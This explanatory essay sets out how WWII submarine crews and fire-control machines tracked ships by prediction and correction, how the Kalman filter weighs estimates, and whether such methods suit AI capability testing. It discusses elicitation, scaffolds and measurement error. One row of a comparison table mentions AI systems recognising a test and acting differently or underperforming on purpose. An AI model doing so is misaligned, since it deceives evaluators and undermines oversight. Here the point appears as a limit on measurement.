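# Tracking a moving target by prediction and correction, and whether the method carries over to measuring AI capabilities

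## The two estimation problems

Tracking means estimating where a moving object is, and where it is heading, from a series of imperfect observations. One common method is prediction and correction. The tracker guesses the object's position and motion, predicts from that guess what the next observation should show, and adjusts the guess if the observation differs. US submarine crews worked this way in the Second World War with the Torpedo Data Computer (TDC), a calculating machine that kept a running prediction of an enemy ship's position between observations. Engineers later expressed the idea mathematically in methods such as the Kalman filter, now common in navigation.

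People who test AI systems have a problem that looks similar. Developers, governments and independent testers want to know what a system can do, for instance whether it can find security flaws in software. Nobody can yet work this out reliably from the billions of numbers inside the system, so testers set it tasks and score the results. The question is whether repeated testing could improve estimates of an AI system's abilities in the way that repeated observations improved estimates of a ship's position.

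### What each observer needs and what each one gets

A submarine officer had to aim at where a ship would be when the torpedo arrived. *Current Doctrine Submarines* (1944), a manual from the US Navy's Submarine Force, Pacific Fleet, lists torpedoes with top speeds of 29 to 46 knots. Even the fastest took about 77 seconds to run 2,000 yards, and in that time a ship travelling at 12 knots moved about 520 yards. So the officer needed to know the target's course and speed as well as its distance and direction.

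The officer could measure some of these quantities much more reliably than others. He could read direction directly from the periscope. For distance, he used the height of the ship's mast, which looks smaller the farther away it is. According to an article from the Naval Submarine League, an American association of submariners, the range in yards through a low-power periscope is 20 times the mast height in feet, divided by the number of scale marks the mast spans. A 100-foot mast spanning one mark is 2,000 yards away. Course was harder because he had to judge the angle at which he was seeing the ship. Another Naval Submarine League article says that periscope operators rely on experience for this. He estimated speed mainly by comparing one look with the next. The looks were short because a raised periscope could give the submarine away. The 1944 doctrine recommended two or more exposures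 of under 30 seconds over a single long one.

Unlike a submarine crew, who must limit their use of the periscope to avoid being seen, an evaluator can usually ask thousands of questions. But each answer provides little information. A coding task might yield only a pass or fail, which depends on the task's difficulty, luck, the wording of the request and the tools available, as well as the ability being measured.

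### A shared vocabulary

The state is the set of quantities to be estimated. A ship's state is its position and velocity, and an AI system's state is its abilities, such as how hard a programming task it can complete.

A probe is any action taken to get an observation, such as raising the periscope, sending a sonar pulse, or asking a test question.

The observer needs a motion model, which is an assumption about how the state changes between probes. Ergen (1952) assumes that the target holds a straight course at constant speed between observations in *Course Interception Navigational Computer*, a patent for a postwar machine with the same job as the TDC. The simplest motion model for an AI system assumes no change. The system's weights, the numbers fixed by training, stay the same from one question to the next, so its abilities should too, at least until the developer releases a new version.

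The observation model relates the state to what the observer should see, including the likely errors. The mast-height rule is an example, and it is subject to two kinds of error. If the officer reads 1.1 marks where the true figure is 1, he gets about 1,820 yards instead of 2,000, and on the next look he may err the other way. If he believes that an 80-foot mast is 100 feet tall, he gets 2,000 yards instead of 1,600, and every later look is wrong by the same proportion. For AI systems, a common choice is item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing that predict success from the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple version in which a system whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of answering correctly. With the scale parameter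 set to 1, a system whose ability is one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance.

The residual is the observed value minus the predicted value. If the crew expects a range of 1,800 yards and measures 1,700, the residual is −100 yards. For a test question, count a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. If the predicted chance of success was 0.73, a pass leaves a residual of 0.27 and a fail leaves −0.73, so the less expected result leaves a residual of greater magnitude. The gain, which is chosen separately, is the fraction of the residual added to the prediction. With a gain of one half, the crew would revise its estimate to 1,750 yards.

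### Why a failed test can mislead

"Ability" can mean several different things, a complication that the ship problem does not raise. Suppose an evaluator asks a language model to write a function that counts the working days between two dates, then runs hidden tests on the code. The first prompt asks only for the code, and the model fails because its function gives wrong answers when the period starts on a weekend. A second prompt asks for the same function but tells the model to list the edge cases first and check its code against them, and the code passes.

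Performance is what the system did on a particular test, and here it failed once and passed once. Capability is what the system can do under stated conditions when it is trying and has suitable help. Its capability stayed the same because nobody altered the model between the prompts. The evaluator changed the elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools or training used to bring performance up to capability. The failure was probably due partly to a propensity, meaning something the system tends to do, because this model answers without checking when left to itself.

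The definition of capability is open to dispute. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin argue in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried", and much of their paper is about what trying could mean for a machine. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present when average performance, over a range of queries and prompts, is clearly above a baseline and survives small changes in wording. The date-counting model might fail this test if most prompts in the range were like the first one. The paper calls a capability "latent" if prompting or steering can bring it out, and "absent" if the model would need training to acquire it.

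The better definition seems to depend on the decision at stake. A company choosing a tool for staff who write hasty prompts cares about the average. Someone worried about misuse cares about what a determined user could get out of the system, which is closer to capability as defined above. Either way, the claim has to include the conditions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists some that an evaluation should record, including the means of access, the settings, any auxiliary tools and the limit on the system's computation.

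Propensities also affect scores, and more skill does not correct for them. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally describes capabilities as what a subject can do and propensities as what it tends to do. In the mathematical account given in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), more capability always helps, whereas a propensity can be too strong or too weak. One example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth the most on average, at $15. A very cautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500, so both get the question wrong even if they can do the arithmetic. The researchers predicted success on tasks better by combining measures of capability and propensity than by using either alone.

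### How much elicitation matters

The date-counting example is invented, but the effect is real and sometimes large. Much of the evidence concerns scaffolds, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and manages its steps. *SWE-Test* (2026), a benchmark for finding software vulnerabilities, tested two Chinese models with a neutral scaffold and with their makers' own. Kimi-K2.6 passed 3.7% of tasks with the neutral scaffold and 16.7% with its maker's. Qwen3.7-Max went from 0.0% to 13.3%. Kimi-K2.6 made more tool calls with the neutral scaffold, so greater activity doesn't explain its higher score with its maker's.

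No scaffold is best for every model. In *ANCHOR* (2026), a test of how coding agents handle competing constraints, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini scored 58.5% with the OpenCode scaffold and 30.8% with Cline, while DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 10.5 points higher with Cline. The top-scoring model also differed between the two scaffolds. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites an older comparison in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of a set of real programming problems with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation.

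By contrast, *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) analysed 143 leaderboard runs, totalling 62,682 attempts at 89 tasks done in a computer terminal, and found that the choice of model accounted for 82 to 93% of the variation in ability between runs and the scaffold for only 4 to 14%. This can be reconciled with the earlier findings, because a scaffold can matter little across a whole leaderboard and still determine whether one tester, with one setup, sees a skill at all. A leaderboard includes weak and strong models, which makes the model's share large, and people who submit to one have presumably tried to get a good score.

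Errors in shaky periscope readings put the ship too near about as often as too far, but poor elicitation pushes scores down. A reliable pass is therefore good evidence that the system can do the task under those conditions, provided that the prompt did not give the answer away, but a fail is much weaker evidence that it cannot. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) says that a model may fail a single item because of random variation in its output, ambiguous wording or a fault in the software that reads its answer. The Submarine Force, Pacific Fleet similarly advised its captains that no single sound bearing could count as accurate. Repeating a test deals with random variation, but not with a prompt that is bad every time.

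### Where the two problems match

| Part of the problem | Ship | AI system | Quality of the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Position, course and speed | Abilities at various kinds of task | Doubtful: no agreed list of abilities exists |
| Probe | Periscope look or sonar pulse | Test question, with its prompt and tools | Good |
| Motion model | Straight course at constant speed | No change while the weights and setup stay fixed | Good for one version, doubtful across versions |
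| Observation model | Mast height and range determine apparent size, plus reading error | Ability and difficulty determine the chance of success | Doubtful: prompts, scaffolds and propensities also matter |
| Residual | Measured range minus predicted range | Result (1 or 0) minus predicted chance of success | Good |
| Reaction to the probe | The ship may turn if its lookouts see the periscope | The system may recognise a test and act differently, or underperform on purpose | Doubtful: the causes and signs differ |

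The doubt about the state is perhaps the deepest. A ship's position and velocity take only a few numbers to describe, and everyone agrees on what they are. For AI systems, even the number of quantities is a choice. Balkır and colleagues estimate one ability per model on each benchmark and metric, while Romero and colleagues describe an annotation scheme that rates tasks on 18 separate demands. A single number for "coding ability" may also hide real differences. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) found that results on a popular coding benchmark can fail to predict results on other coding tasks. Stronger models were still ahead on most tasks, but the benchmark was less reliable for choosing between models with similar scores. The paper calls its evidence of reversed rankings suggestive rather than definitive.

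### What it would mean for the method to transfer

The claim that tracking methods carry over to AI evaluation could mean at least three things, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the method's steps carry over. An evaluator can start with an estimate, predict a result, run a test and correct the estimate. The adaptive tests that Balkır and colleagues build on already work this way. A program picks the question expected to be most informative at the current estimate of ability, scores the answer, updates the estimate and repeats until the uncertainty is small enough.

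The method's guarantees of accuracy carry over to measuring AI capabilities only if their assumptions hold there. If a quantity stays fixed and the errors in measuring it are independent and average out to zero, averaging 16 measurements cuts the typical error to a quarter of a single measurement's. Similar results hold for moving targets when the motion and observation models are right. If the observation model is wrong, the calculated margin of error still shrinks, but around the wrong value. The officer who has the wrong mast height gets an increasingly steady reading of a false range, and the evaluator who repeats a poor prompt gets a precise estimate of performance under that prompt. Balkır and colleagues explicitly assume that benchmark scores reflect a capability of interest, and they aim to recover the ranking that the full benchmark would produce.

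The remaining possibility is that the results are good enough to act on, even without a guarantee. The 1944 doctrine required submarine crews always to fire a spread of torpedoes, covering at least 80% of the target's length and as much as 200% when the estimates were poor, so that a moderate error could still produce a hit. How much error an evaluator can tolerate also depends on the decision. When *Model or Scaffold?* predicted the success rates of runs it had left out of its analysis, using other runs with the same model and the same scaffold, it was off by 4.1 percentage points on average. That is accurate enough to choose between systems 20 points apart, but not 2 points apart. It would offer little reassurance to someone deciding whether a system is safe to release, if the worry is a skill on which the system scores zero under one scaffold and 13% under another.

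## How the Torpedo Data Computer tracked a target

Most of the torpedoes that US submarines fired in the Second World War could not steer towards a ship. They followed a path that the crew set before firing and could not correct afterwards. *Torpedo Fire Control*, a chapter of the US Navy textbook *Naval Ordnance and Gunnery*, explains the problem for destroyers, which had to put a fairly slow underwater missile on a course to meet a moving ship. Submarines had much the same problem, usually with a worse view of the target.

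The crew had to aim ahead of the ship, so an error in its estimated speed could make them miss. After a torpedo run of 77 seconds, an error of 3 knots would put the ship about 130 yards from where they expected it, roughly the length of a cargo ship. The crew also needed to know where the ship was when they fired, but they looked through the periscope only at intervals, and a ship at 12 knots covers 400 yards in a minute.

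The TDC had a section for each of these jobs. The position keeper continuously estimated the target's position. The angle solver used that estimate to calculate the setting for the torpedo's gyroscope, the spinning device that held the torpedo on its course.

### Fitting the machine into a submarine

An April 1995 article in the magazine of the Naval Submarine League describes the restoration of the TDC on USS *Pampanito*, a museum submarine in San Francisco, and traces the machine's history. The ARMA Corporation built the first version, the Mark I, and the Navy installed it in USS *Seal* in 1938. It was too big for the conning tower, the small compartment from which the captain directed an attack, so it went into the control room below, where it doubled as the navigator's chart table. The captain and the executive officer, who ran the computer, had to shout to each other through the open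 hatch.

ARMA made only 28 of these. The Ford Instrument Company designed a smaller Mark II that did fit in the conning tower, but it was busy with orders for surface ships and seems to have built only about 12. ARMA's Mark III became the main submarine computer of the war. A later upgrade, the Mark IV, added a third section that showed radar, sonar and periscope readings together, so the crew could check one against another.

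German and Japanese submarines had machines that could compute a torpedo setting for a fixed moment in the future. According to the Naval Submarine League, these machines did not track the target, so US crews had a real advantage. Surface warships already used larger computers that tracked targets, and the TDC's designers made such a computer small enough for a submarine.

### Setting the torpedo's course

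Lone Sentry's *Torpedo Data Computer*, a web page with extracts from the Navy's June 1944 manual for the Mark III (Ordnance Pamphlet 1056), describes the torpedo's path. The torpedo first ran straight out of the tube for a fixed distance, called the reach, then turned along a circular arc and ran straight to the target. The angle solver calculated the size of the turn, called the gyro angle. A submarine with a TDC therefore did not have to point along the torpedo's course before firing.

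The basic calculation is simple if one ignores the reach and the turn. For the torpedo to meet the ship, both must move across the submarine's line of sight at the same speed. If the ship is crossing that line at right angles at 12 knots and the torpedo runs at 46 knots, the crew should aim about 15 degrees ahead of the ship, because 46 × sin 15° is about 12.

The reach and the turn complicate this because the length of the torpedo's run depends on the gyro angle, but the right gyro angle depends on where the target will be at the end of the run. The TDC fed results back and forth between its two sections until they agreed. The restorers of the *Pampanito* machine saw this when they first applied full power, according to the Naval Submarine League. Many of the dials spun in every direction, slowed within seconds and then settled. After that, the machine continuously updated the gyro angle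 and sent it to the torpedoes in both torpedo rooms.

### The position keeper's two equations

The angle solver could be no more accurate than the position it received. To keep that position current, the position keeper needed the rates at which the target's range and bearing were changing. The 1944 manual gives two equations for these rates, which use the following quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning | How a submarine crew got it |
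|---|---|---|
| So | The submarine's own speed | Automatically, from the ship's log, an instrument that measures speed through the water |
| Br | Relative bearing: the angle clockwise from the submarine's bow to the target | Periscope, sonar or radar |
| R | Range: the distance to the target | Periscope, sonar or radar |
| S | The target's speed | Estimate |
| A | Angle on the bow: the angle clockwise from the target's bow to the submarine | Estimate by eye |

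Both equations come from splitting each vessel's speed into two parts, one along the line of sight and one across it.

The parts along the line change the range. If the submarine points straight at the target, Br is zero and all of the submarine's speed goes into closing the distance. If the target is directly to one side, Br is 90 degrees and none of it does. In between, the submarine closes at So cos Br. The same reasoning gives S cos A for the target, so:

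rate at which R falls = So cos Br + S cos A

A negative result means that the vessels are moving apart.

The parts across the line make it swing. Suppose the target lies off the submarine's starboard (right-hand) bow and shows its own starboard side. Seen from the submarine, the target moves to the right, while the submarine itself moves to the left of the line. Both movements swing the line clockwise, and together they come to So sin Br + S sin A. How far the line swings also depends on the range. At 4,000 yards it takes about 70 yards of sideways movement to change the bearing by one degree, and at 2,000 yards it takes about 35. Hence:

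R × bearing rate = So sin Br + S sin A

The bearing rate here is in radians, and one radian is about 57.3 degrees. The bearing is the true bearing, measured from north, so it does not change just because the submarine turns.

Suppose the submarine makes 3 knots and the target is 4,000 yards away, 30 degrees off the submarine's starboard bow. The target makes 12 knots, and its angle on the bow is 60 degrees. The range falls at 3 cos 30° + 12 cos 60°, or 8.6 knots. At 2,000 yards to the nautical mile, one knot is 33.3 yards a minute, so the range falls by about 287 yards a minute. The speed across the line of sight is 3 sin 30° + 12 sin 60°, or 11.9 knots, which is about 396 yards a minute. Dividing this by the range of 4,000 yards gives 0.099 radians a minute, so the bearing changes by about 5.7 degrees a minute.

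These rates hold only for an instant, because both angles grow as the line of sight swings. The range then falls more slowly and the bearing changes faster. Applying the first rates for a whole minute would give a range of 3,713 yards and a swing of 5.7 degrees. If both vessels hold their courses and speeds, the correct figures are 3,734 yards and 6.1 degrees. Such errors would build up over a long approach, so the machine had to keep recalculating the rates.

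### Running the equations forward with gears

*Rangekeeper Mark I, Mod. 3*, a chapter of a US Navy training text, explains how a related machine on ships with large guns tracked a target so that gunners could aim ahead of it. The rangekeeper's tracking section solved the same two equations.

Mechanisms called component solvers split each ship's speed into parts along and across the line of sight. A differential, a set of gears whose output shaft turns by the sum of its two inputs, added the two ships' speeds along the line to give the range rate. A second differential added their speeds across the line, and another mechanism divided that sum by the range to give the bearing rate.

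Integrators then turned the rates into distances and angles. In a common design, a motor turns a flat disc at constant speed and a small wheel rests on the disc's surface. The wheel doesn't turn at the centre of the disc, and it turns faster the farther out it sits. If gears hold the wheel at a distance from the centre proportional to the range rate, the total amount it turns is proportional to the change in range. The wheel turns backwards on the other side of the centre, so the same device can also handle a growing range.

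The rangekeeper added the output of one integrator to the starting range and the output of another to the starting bearing. The new bearing changed the angles in the component solvers, and the new range changed the division, so the rates stayed up to date.

The gyrocompass and the log automatically fed the submarine's own course and speed into the TDC, so the crew could turn the submarine without losing track of the target. They could also keep tracking with the periscope down or when smoke hid the ship. The calculations depended on finely made parts. The Naval Submarine League says that the surfaces of the integrator wheels look like mirrors, and that a heater kept the position keeper at 74 degrees to prevent moisture and preserve the fit of the parts.

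The *Pampanito* restorers tested their machine on the most extreme problem in the manual, in which the submarine and the target approach each other at high speed, and judged the result acceptably close to the required answer. This is good evidence that the mechanism could follow fast-changing rates when given the right starting values, though nobody on patrol could be sure of those values.

### Correcting the estimate by trial and error

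*Rangekeeper Mark I, Mod. 3* treats the ship's own course and speed as accurate, along with the target's bearing, which observers could see easily and continuously. The target's range could be badly wrong, depending on visibility and distance, and so could its course and speed.

A submarine crew had a reliable bearing on the target ship but doubtful figures for its range, course and speed. They could check their speed estimate against the size of the ship's bow wave or against its propeller turns, which the sound operator counted.

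The rangekeeper's operator tested the doubtful inputs by comparing the values the machine computed, called "generated" values, with the observed ones. For range, he used a moving strip of paper on which a pencil traced the generated range. He marked each range from the rangefinders on the same strip and drew an average line through the marks. If the two lines had different slopes, and the rangefinders were giving the right range rate, the computed rate was wrong because the target's course, speed or both were set incorrectly. If the lines were parallel but apart, the rate was right and only the range needed changing.

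For bearing, the machine subtracted the generated value from the observed one and used the difference, or residual, to move a wire. The wire normally lay over a button whose position showed the target's course and speed settings. When the two bearings differed, the wire moved off the button in the direction the operator should shift the button.

The operator then adjusted the target's course and speed by trial and error until the range rate and the bearing rate were both right. The earlier example shows why he needed to watch both. Suppose the machine is set for a target at 12 knots with an angle on the bow of 60 degrees, but observers find the range falling by 387 yards a minute and the bearing changing by 5.8 degrees a minute.

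| Target setting | Range falls by (yards a minute) | Bearing changes by (degrees a minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 knots, 60° | 287 | 5.7 |
| 15 knots, 60° | 337 | 6.9 |
| 12 knots, 50° | 344 | 5.1 |
| 14 knots, 50° | 387 | 5.8 |

With the original setting, the bearing rate is almost right and the range rate is 100 yards a minute too low. Raising the speed to 15 knots improves the range rate but makes the bearing change too fast. Changing only the angle, to 50 degrees, also improves the range rate but makes the bearing change too slowly. A speed of 14 knots and an angle of 50 degrees match both observations.

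The operator could in principle have calculated this answer directly. The observed range rate is 11.6 knots, and subtracting the submarine's 2.6 knots leaves 9.0 for S cos A. Multiplying the observed bearing rate by the range gives 12.2 knots across the line of sight, and subtracting the submarine's 1.5 knots leaves 10.7 for S sin A. Only a speed of 14 knots and an angle of 50 degrees fit both figures. But the second step uses the range, which is uncertain, so agreement with the observations does not always prove that the settings are right.

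According to *Rangekeeper Mark I, Mod. 3*, rangekeeper operators depended largely on the spotter's estimate of the target's course instead of searching over every course and speed. This made the search easier, but a confident mistake by the spotter could make the speed setting wrong too. If the operator in the example accepted an angle on the bow of 60 degrees, no speed would match both rates, and he would have to choose a compromise.

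The TDC's operator followed the same procedure with less information. A gunnery team could often watch its target continuously, but a submarine crew might get only a few short looks. At each look, the crew compared the target's measured position with the position keeper's prediction, and the operator entered corrections with hand cranks. Terry Lindell, who helped get the Mark IV on the museum submarine USS *Cod* working again, writes that an accurate track typically took three or four observations under good conditions. He gives no trial results to support the figure, and good conditions presumably meant that the target didn't turn between looks.

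One comparison was not enough, because an early disagreement could be mostly a bad reading. If the speed setting is wrong by 1 knot, the prediction is off by only 33 yards after one minute and 100 yards after three. A range reading at 4,000 yards that is 5% too high is off by 200 yards. The operator therefore had to judge how much of an early disagreement to act on. A speed error becomes clearer with time, because the gap it causes keeps growing while the errors in individual readings do not.

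### Making the correction automatic

Ergen proposed a way to remove the trial and error in a patent he filed in 1948 and assigned to the Radio Corporation of America (RCA). The patent describes an electrical design with the same two sections as the TDC, but with voltages representing the distances and speeds that the TDC represented with rotating shafts. A brake locks the shaft for the target's course between observations, so the assumption that the target travels straight is built into the hardware.

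The design measures positions along two directions, the target's estimated heading and a line at right angles to it. This is convenient because the target's estimated velocity then has no sideways part. When the operator makes an observation, the machine finds the difference between the observed and predicted positions in each direction. It divides these differences by the time since the last observation, which turns a distance into a speed, and adds the results to the estimated velocity:

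corrected velocity = estimated velocity + (observed position − predicted position) ÷ elapsed time

The machine then works out the target's new speed and heading, turns its two reference directions to match the heading, and sets the target's position to the observed one. After that, it goes back to predicting until the next observation.

Suppose the crew estimate a target's speed at 12 knots and look again after three minutes. Three-minute intervals made plotting by hand simpler, because a ship covers 100 yards in that time for each knot of speed. The target should have run 1,200 yards. The crew see it 300 yards further along its expected course than predicted and 400 yards to one side, so it is 500 yards from the predicted position.

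An error of 300 yards in three minutes is 100 yards a minute, or 3 knots, and an error of 400 yards in the same time is 4 knots. The target is therefore moving at 12 + 3 = 15 knots along the old heading and 4 knots across it. By Pythagoras's theorem, its speed is √(15² + 4²), or about 15.5 knots. Its course differs from the old one by the angle whose tangent is 4/15, or about 15 degrees.

If the crew corrected only the target's position and not its speed and course, the position keeper would be right for a moment but 500 yards off again three minutes later. With all three corrected, it predicts that the target will move another 1,500 yards along the old heading and 400 yards to the side, and the next observation should match if the target holds its course.

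However, the new velocity is only an average over the time between the two looks, as Ergen notes. If a ship at a steady 12 knots turns by 60 degrees halfway between the looks, the calculation gives a speed of 10.4 knots on a heading midway between the old and new ones, which the ship never followed. If the ship then stays on its new course, the prediction will be 600 yards out after three more minutes. US crews expected their targets to zigzag, and after each turn they tried to fire as soon as they had worked out the new course.

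Errors in the observations cause a different problem, because the automatic correction treats every difference as real motion. In the 12-knot example, suppose the first look put the ship 150 yards behind its true position and the second put it 150 yards ahead. The 300-yard difference along the course would then come entirely from bad readings, and the machine would be set to 15.5 knots when the ship's true speed was about 12.6. Waiting longer between looks would reduce the speed error, since the same 300 yards over six minutes would add only 1.5 knots, but it would also give the ship more time to turn.

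Ergen's machine always uses a gain of one for the target's position and changes the velocity by the full amount needed to explain the difference, whether the observation came from a clear view at close range or a hurried look in bad weather. A TDC operator who doubted an observation could turn the cranks only part of the way and wait for the next one, but he had to decide from experience how far to turn them.

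## How a Kalman filter weighs prediction against observation

*A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems* (1960), by the engineer Rudolf Kalman, gives a rule for how far to correct an estimate. A Kalman filter predicts and corrects in a loop, as the wartime crews did, but it also tracks how wrong its estimate is likely to be. It sets the gain by comparing that likely error with the likely error of the new observation.

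In the earlier range example, the crew expected 1,800 yards, measured 1,700 and used a gain of one half. That is the right gain if both figures are typically off by the same amount, say 100 yards. If the prediction is typically off by only 50 yards, the gain drops to 0.2 and the estimate moves only to 1,780. The rule is:

gain = prediction variance ÷ (prediction variance + observation variance)

Variance is the average squared error, and the "typical error" is its square root, the standard deviation. In the second case, 50² ÷ (50² + 100²) = 0.2.

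The correction also makes the estimate more certain. The new variance is (1 − gain) × prediction variance, so a prediction and an observation that are each typically off by 100 yards combine into an estimate that is typically off by about 71. The uncertainty then grows again until the next observation.

### The predict and update equations

A ship's state has several parts, and *An Introduction to the Kalman Filter* (Welch and Bishop, 1995) gives the equations for handling them together. The capital letters in these equations are matrices, tables of numbers that act on the whole state at once.

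| Step | Equation | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the state | x⁻ = A x | Move the estimate forward using the motion model |
| Predict its uncertainty | P⁻ = A P Aᵀ + Q | Carry the old uncertainty forward and add some for random changes in the state |
| Find the gain | K = P⁻Hᵀ (H P⁻Hᵀ + R)⁻¹ | Divide the prediction's uncertainty by that of the prediction and observation together |
| Correct the state | x = x⁻ + K (z − H x⁻) | Add the gain times the residual |
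| Correct its uncertainty | P = (I − K H) P⁻ | Reduce the uncertainty, by more if the gain is high |

Here x is the estimated state, P is its uncertainty, and a raised minus sign marks a value before the new observation. A is the motion model, H is the observation model and z is the observation. Q is the variance of the random changes in the state, and R is the variance of the observation errors. I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. A raised T marks the transpose of a matrix, and a raised −1 marks its inverse.

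For a ship moving along one axis, x holds a position and a speed. A adds speed × elapsed time to the position, and H picks out the position, the only quantity the crew observes. P holds the variance of each quantity and their covariance, which measures how much the two errors vary together. If the speed estimate is too high, the predicted position will probably be too far ahead, so the filter can use an observation of position to correct the speed as well.

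### What the filter assumes

The equations give the best result only under certain conditions:

- The state changes by a known linear rule, apart from random changes. A straight course at constant speed is such a rule.
- The random changes average out to zero, are independent from one interval to the next, and have a known variance.
- The observation depends on the state by a known linear rule, apart from random errors.
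- Those errors average out to zero, are independent of one another and of the random changes in the state, and have a known variance.
- The starting estimate comes with a correct figure for its own uncertainty.

If all of these hold, no other method that combines the observations linearly has a smaller average squared error. If the random changes, the observation errors and the starting uncertainty also follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions, the filter's output is exactly what Bayes' rule gives. *Filtering Beats Fine-Tuning* (Kiruluta, 2026), which applies the filter to language models, explains this equivalence.

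Submarine tracking breaks several of these conditions. A wrong mast height puts every range off in the same direction, so the errors do not average out to zero. A ship that zigzags makes occasional large turns, which look little like small independent changes. Range and bearing are also not linear functions of position. The usual remedy is the extended Kalman filter, which replaces the curved relationship with a straight-line approximation around the current estimate. Welch and Bishop describe it as an ad hoc method that only approximates the Bayesian answer. (A pass or fail on a test question isn't linear in ability either, so it needs a different update.)

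Setting the variances is also difficult in practice. According to Welch and Bishop, engineers can usually find the observation variance from sample measurements taken beforehand. The variance of the random changes is harder to find because nobody can observe the state directly, and engineers often adjust it until the filter performs well.

### The 12-knot example again

In the earlier example, a second look after three minutes put the ship 300 yards ahead of its predicted position and 400 yards to one side. Ergen's machine used the whole residual. In filter terms, it had a fixed gain of 1 for position and 1 divided by the elapsed time for velocity.

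A Kalman filter needs more information to make the correction. Suppose each look is typically off by 200 yards on each axis, the crew's original velocity estimate is typically off by 3 knots on each axis, and the ship doesn't change velocity between the looks. The two axes can then be treated separately.

An error of 3 knots produces a position error of 300 yards in three minutes. The prediction also contains the 200-yard error of the first look, so its variance is 200² + 300² = 130,000. The second look has an observation variance of 40,000, so the total is 170,000. The position gain is therefore 130,000 ÷ 170,000, or about 0.76.

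The filter corrects velocity using only the part of the prediction's error that comes from velocity. That part is 300² = 90,000, so the filter makes 90,000 ÷ 170,000, or about 53%, of the full correction. Where Ergen's machine would add 3 knots along the old heading and 4 knots across it, the filter adds 1.6 and 2.1.

| | Full correction | Kalman filter |
|---|---|---|
| Change in position, along and across | 300 and 400 yards | 229 and 306 yards |
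| New velocity, along and across | 15 and 4 knots | 13.6 and 2.1 knots |
| New speed | 15.5 knots | 13.8 knots |
| Change of course | 15° | 9° |
| Typical position error on each axis | 200 yards | 175 yards |
| Typical velocity error on each axis | 2.8 knots | 2.1 knots |

The full correction has a typical velocity error of 2.8 knots because it depends entirely on the difference between two looks. Each look is off by 200 yards, so their difference is typically off by 283 yards, and 283 yards in three minutes is 2.8 knots. That is barely better than the crew's initial 3-knot error. The filter has a smaller error because it keeps some of the original estimate.

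This advantage depends on the crew knowing how good their original estimate was. If it was typically off by 6 knots but they entered 3, the filter's new velocity would typically be off by 3.2 knots, which is worse than the full correction, and the filter would still calculate an error of 2.1 knots. A Kalman filter would make the full correction if the crew knew nothing about the target's velocity beforehand or if their observations were perfect, so the full correction is sensible for a crew with good instruments and a poor first guess.

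### How a filter becomes overconfident

If the ship keeps its course and the crew keep looking every three minutes, the filter relies more and more on its own prediction. The figures below show this change in the example, with no allowance for random changes.

| Look | Position gain | Share of the full velocity correction | Typical velocity error, according to the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 0.76 | 0.53 | 2.1 knots |
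| 3rd | 0.74 | 0.41 | 1.3 knots |
| 4th | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.9 knots |
| 10th | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.2 knots |

This is exactly right for a ship that never turns, because ten looks contain far more information than one. But suppose the ship turns by 60 degrees just after the tenth look and stays at 12 knots. It now moves sideways from its old track at 10.4 knots. Two looks later, even if the crew's readings are perfect, the filter estimates the sideways speed at only 1.1 knots. Its position estimate is 1,200 yards off to the side, while the typical error it calculates is about 110 yards.

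This happens because the equations for P and K contain the motion model, the observation model and the assumed variances, but not the observations. The calculated uncertainty therefore shrinks at the same rate whether the residuals are small or large. If the motion model is wrong, the filter can end up giving almost no weight to the observations that show the error.

Engineers call the extreme case divergence. Fitzgerald (1971) showed in *Divergence of the Kalman filter* that under certain conditions the average squared error can grow without limit. A common remedy is to assume larger random changes in the state, but he found that this may or may not cure the problem.

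### Using residuals to test the model

Although the residuals don't affect the calculated uncertainty, they can show whether it is believable, because the filter also predicts how large they should be. In the 12-knot example, the prediction and observation variances add up to 170,000, so a typical residual on each axis is √170,000, or about 412 yards. The actual residuals of 300 and 400 yards are unremarkable. The ship may have turned, but errors in the first guess and the two observations would explain the disagreement just as well.

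After ten looks, the expected size of a residual is about 242 yards. The 60-degree turn produces residuals of 600 yards along the old heading and 1,039 yards across it. One way to combine them into a single score is to divide each by its expected size, square the results and add them. If the model is right and the errors are normal, the score averages 2 and exceeds 6 on about one look in 20. The turn gives a score of about 25, which a ship on a steady course would produce about once in 200,000 looks.

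Smaller turns take longer to show. After a turn of 10 degrees, the next four sideways residuals would be about 208, 341, 426 and 481 yards if the readings were perfect. The first is below the expected size and the last is only about twice that size, but all four are on the same side. When the model is right, residuals are independent and fall on either side equally often, so a run this lopsided would happen by chance only about once in 500 sets of four looks.

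*Mathematical Concepts of the Automatic Statistical Processing Fire Control Computer* (Gagnon and Callanon, 1961), a design study by the submarine builder Electric Boat for the US Navy, uses runs of this kind to detect when a target has turned. The system used least squares rather than a Kalman filter. It fitted the line with the smallest total of squared errors to the target's past sonar bearings, and extended that line to predict the next bearings. For about two minutes, it added up the differences between the measured and predicted bearings. Random errors largely cancel in such a sum, while the differences caused by a turn accumulate. From the total, the system calculated the probability that the target had turned. If it found no turn, it added the new bearings to the history and fitted the line again; otherwise, it discarded the old history and started again.

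The study's results are theoretical and assume a bearing every two seconds with a typical error of 0.2 degrees. For one long-range target with four minutes of history, the calculated probability of a turn reached 0.75 after one minute and 0.97 after two. For a harder-to-detect turn 10 nautical miles away, the probability rose from 0.26 after one minute to 0.99 after three.

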